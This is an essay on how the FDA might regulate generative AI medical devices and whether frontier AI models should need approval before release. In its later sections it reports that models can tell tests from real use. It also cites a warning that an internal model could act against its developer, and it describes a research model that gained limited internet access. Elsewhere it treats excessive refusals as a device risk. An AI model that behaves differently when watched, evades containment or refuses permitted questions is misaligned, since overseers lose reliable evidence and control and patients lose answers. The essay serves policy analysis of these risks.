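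The FDA proposes testing devices in long conversations and with people who try to steer them off task, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A device would also fail if it refused questions it should answer.

The safest design leaves the language model little to decide. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives the example of UpDoc, which it describes as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA cleared UpDoc through 510(k) in December 2025. However, MedTech Dive quotes a health department spokesperson as saying that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Both could be right, because an earlier FDA paper used that term only for devices in which generative methods are "integral", and UpDoc's medical decisions may come from its fixed protocol.

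Grading a model's answers is harder than restricting its task. Experts can agree on where the tip of a feeding tube is, but there are many acceptable ways to answer a worried patient, and a model can produce a different answer each time it gets the same question. The FDA suggests comparing such answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a "median clinician in practice". The second standard is lower, since about half of clinicians do better than the median.

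Clinicians' time is expensive, so the FDA would also accept a language model as the examiner if it is qualified and independent of the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested. Innolitics suggests having people mark 1,000 of 10,000 reports, then training a model on their marks to do the rest. This could work well for common errors. But if 1% of the reports contain a dangerous error, people would mark only about ten of those reports, too few to tell whether the trained model misses a tenth of such errors or a third.

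### When the supplier changes the model

Many manufacturers will use a foundation model, a general model that a supplier runs for many customers, instead of training a language model themselves. Their device will send each question to that model along with the manufacturer's instructions. The supplier can then change how the device behaves without modifying the device itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies and model versions among the things the supplier controls. If the supplier makes its model more cautious about drugs, for instance, a dosing assistant may start refusing questions it answered in testing.

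The device maker usually knows little about how the model was trained or what changed in an update. The FDA suggests addressing this with a voluntary master file, in which the supplier would confidentially describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the product, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA notes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and those that earn most of their money outside medicine may not submit a file.

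Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which engineers call pinning. A manufacturer can also download a model with published weights and run it on its own computers. Only downloading gives the manufacturer the control that GE has, because the supplier can retire a pinned version. With either option, a frozen language model goes out of date as treatment guidelines change, which is a form of drift.

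According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks about using contracts and technical controls to handle updates. A useful contract would require notice of every change and keep the old version running long enough for the device manufacturer to test the new one, though it couldn't ensure that the new version passes.

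Retesting is also the only protection against changes that the supplier doesn't announce. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch them. A nightly test would probably catch broad changes, such as many new refusals, but not rare errors. Suppose an update makes the device give dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. A run of 500 test conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one dangerous answer. Repeating the same 500 every night adds little if none of them triggers the error. For a 95% chance, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 varied conversations. If the device has 10,000 conversations a day, patients get about ten dangerous answers a day until the error is found and fixed.

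Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer could treat a supplier's update like any other retrained model, testing it and switching only if it passes. This requires the supplier to give advance notice and let the manufacturer stay on a pinned version. Otherwise the plan fails, because an unannounced update puts an untested version into use before the manufacturer can decide whether to switch. The MDR has a similar gap, because section 4.10 covers changes that the manufacturer plans.

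### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging each function of a generative device by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble
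- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The possible consequences affect the risk ranking whether a model only gives information or acts autonomously. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high. Similarly, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

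The FDA would assess what an output does, regardless of how it is labelled. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Functions for patients may be rated as higher risk than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The agency also counts excessive caution as a risk, since a device that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm too.

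*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the severity and likelihood of harm in ISO 14971. The consequences axis is close to severity. The independence axis covers part of likelihood, because an error is more likely to reach the patient if nobody checks it. But neither axis measures how often the device is wrong, so a position on the grid can determine only how much evidence a device needs. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify that amount for any part of the grid, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

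### Examining a device like a doctor

Generative devices have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA proposes to evaluate them roughly the way doctors are evaluated, who qualify without being tested on every case they might see. The manufacturer would test the finished device, including its instructions and filters, because results for the foundation model alone would not show how the device behaves.

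The first stage is an examination without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when the same question is worded differently. One area applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. These systems would have to notice when a tool returns an error and stop for a human check before an irreversible action. Each device would be tested only in the areas that fit its purpose and risk.

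The second stage is confirmation in clinical use. In order of increasing rigour, the manufacturer could:

1. run the device on records of real patients
2. run it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from staff (shadow deployment)
3. have trained actors play patients
4. ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
5. conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

A low-risk device might need only the first or second of these. The FDA also asks how large such studies should be, since the usual calculations for sensitivity don't suit open-ended answers.

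The comparison with doctors supports testing a broad range of skills, but it does not support assuming that a good score carries over to untested cases. A doctor who answers hard questions correctly can almost certainly answer easy ones, because both depend on the same years of training, but a language model may fail an easy question after passing a hard one. Its training data may also have included a public test, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data and run part of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If these organisations kept the questions secret, models would be less likely to have memorised the answers. The same arrangement would also benefit today's change plans.

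### Less testing in exchange for more monitoring?

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty when authorising a generative device if the manufacturer closely monitors the device afterwards. The manufacturer could periodically repeat the original examination, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. It adds that these studies can bankrupt a company before it has any income. Innolitics would gain from the change, which it has advocated since 2024, but its argument about unpredictable failures is sound, especially when the supplier may replace the model a few months after the study.

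Smaller tests put patients at greater risk, however. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 200. Passing a test of 3,000 conversations without a failure can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and this device would almost certainly not pass. Passing a test of 300 can rule out only a rate above 1 in 100, and this device has a 22% chance of passing. If it then has 10,000 conversations a month, about 50 patients a month get dangerous advice. Clinicians who read a random 200 of the 10,000 conversations each month would find one case on average, and in 37% of months they would find none.

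It is reasonable to accept evidence gathered after release in place of evidence gathered before it when errors are easy to notice and correct, such as an unclear explanation of a test result, but not when a device starts stroke treatment. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this substitution.

### What the comments disagreed about

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is about who should answer for a device's errors. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That argument is good where a doctor can't check an output. But the device manufacturer and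 the model's supplier may be different companies. The FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible, although only the supplier may know what changed in the model.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them as an unofficial replacement for the legal risk classes. The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place the same function differently. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products that fall just below them.

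The Chamber rejects the assumption that a function is riskier simply because a patient uses it. It correctly notes that a tool that collects questions for the next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends changing a dose today. But the FDA is concerned with who can catch an error, and in both examples that depends on whether a clinician sees the output before the patient acts on it.

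The Chamber also dislikes testing "competency", a word that could suggest a device has the general ability of a doctor. It would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and state where the device is unreliable. The two approaches overlap, since most of the FDA's ten areas are also tasks. But the Chamber's wording is safer for hospitals, because a certificate of "competency" may encourage staff to use a device for things nobody tested.

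After the FDA's advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, stakeholders disagreed about whether the agency needed new methods at all. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to market, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*. Industry was divided, since CTA, which represents technology companies, complained that there were no standard ways to prove that such tools are accurate or to monitor them.

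### Should frontier models need approval before release?

In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that AI systems should pass a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It proposed risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release, with licences as one possible means of enforcement.

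The best argument for requiring approval before release is that a developer has strong commercial reasons to release a model and is also the main judge of whether it is safe. A regulator that can refuse permission can make the developer produce convincing evidence first, rather than having to prove harm after millions of people have started to use the model. Approval could also cover later changes, since a developer can replace a model for all its users overnight and a review of only the first version would soon be out of date.

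Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the approach would transfer easily to general-purpose models. They argue that the regulated product is hard to define, that nobody can yet put probabilities on many of the possible harms, and that several companies share responsibility for how a model is used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, add that safety depends on context. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or phishing.

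A regulator could partly avoid the problem that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose by testing for specific hazards, such as whether the model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus. It could fix that question and the acceptance criteria in advance, as for a device. But such a test can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, because someone with better prompts or more time might get useful help where the testers got none.

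A general-purpose model may also behave differently during a test if it recognises that it is being assessed, which an X-ray detector has no comparable way of doing. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model tested told test conversations from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A review before release can also come too late. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that while a model is still in internal use, someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. Device law rarely has to consider this, because an unreleased feeding-tube detector on a company's server can't hurt anyone. This is the most serious objection to approval in its usual form, but it is an argument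 for starting the review earlier.

### How the laboratories' own reviews compare

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says a model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. In the same month, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training.

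| | FDA change plan | OpenAI's reviews | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control before a version leaves research | None by the FDA | Containment, and a review before staff use | Evaluators inside, and a government power to block training |
| Who judges the new version | The company, by criteria the FDA has authorised | OpenAI, under its own procedure | Outside testers as well as the company |
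| If the company breaks the rules | The FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction | OpenAI decides | Depends on the final law |

A safety case resembles the technical documentation for a device, but OpenAI sets the rules for the review and can change them. A company with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can't loosen an acceptance criterion after a disappointing test without going back to the FDA. AI laboratories could similarly agree on limits with an outside body before training ends. They could also test each model against both its predecessor and the last version that outsiders examined in full. The main elements of Amodei's outline include an outside check but no equivalent of either measure.

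Device regulators have few equivalents to the controls OpenAI uses during development. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Safety then depends on limits that hold whatever the model does, as with the fixed limits around a learned robot planner. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. It now uses its strongest models to test the containment continually.

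David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large laboratories can indeed afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new competitors can. The same is true of device makers, and the FDA usually responds by requiring less evidence for lower-risk products. Amodei's plan covers only frontier laboratories, which limits the burden on small companies but not on a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

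Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would guarantee assessors a minimum amount of time, whereas the EU's new time limits for notified bodies set a maximum, to protect manufacturers from slow assessors. Sixty days may be enough to run prepared tests, but probably not to design new ones for an unexpected ability.
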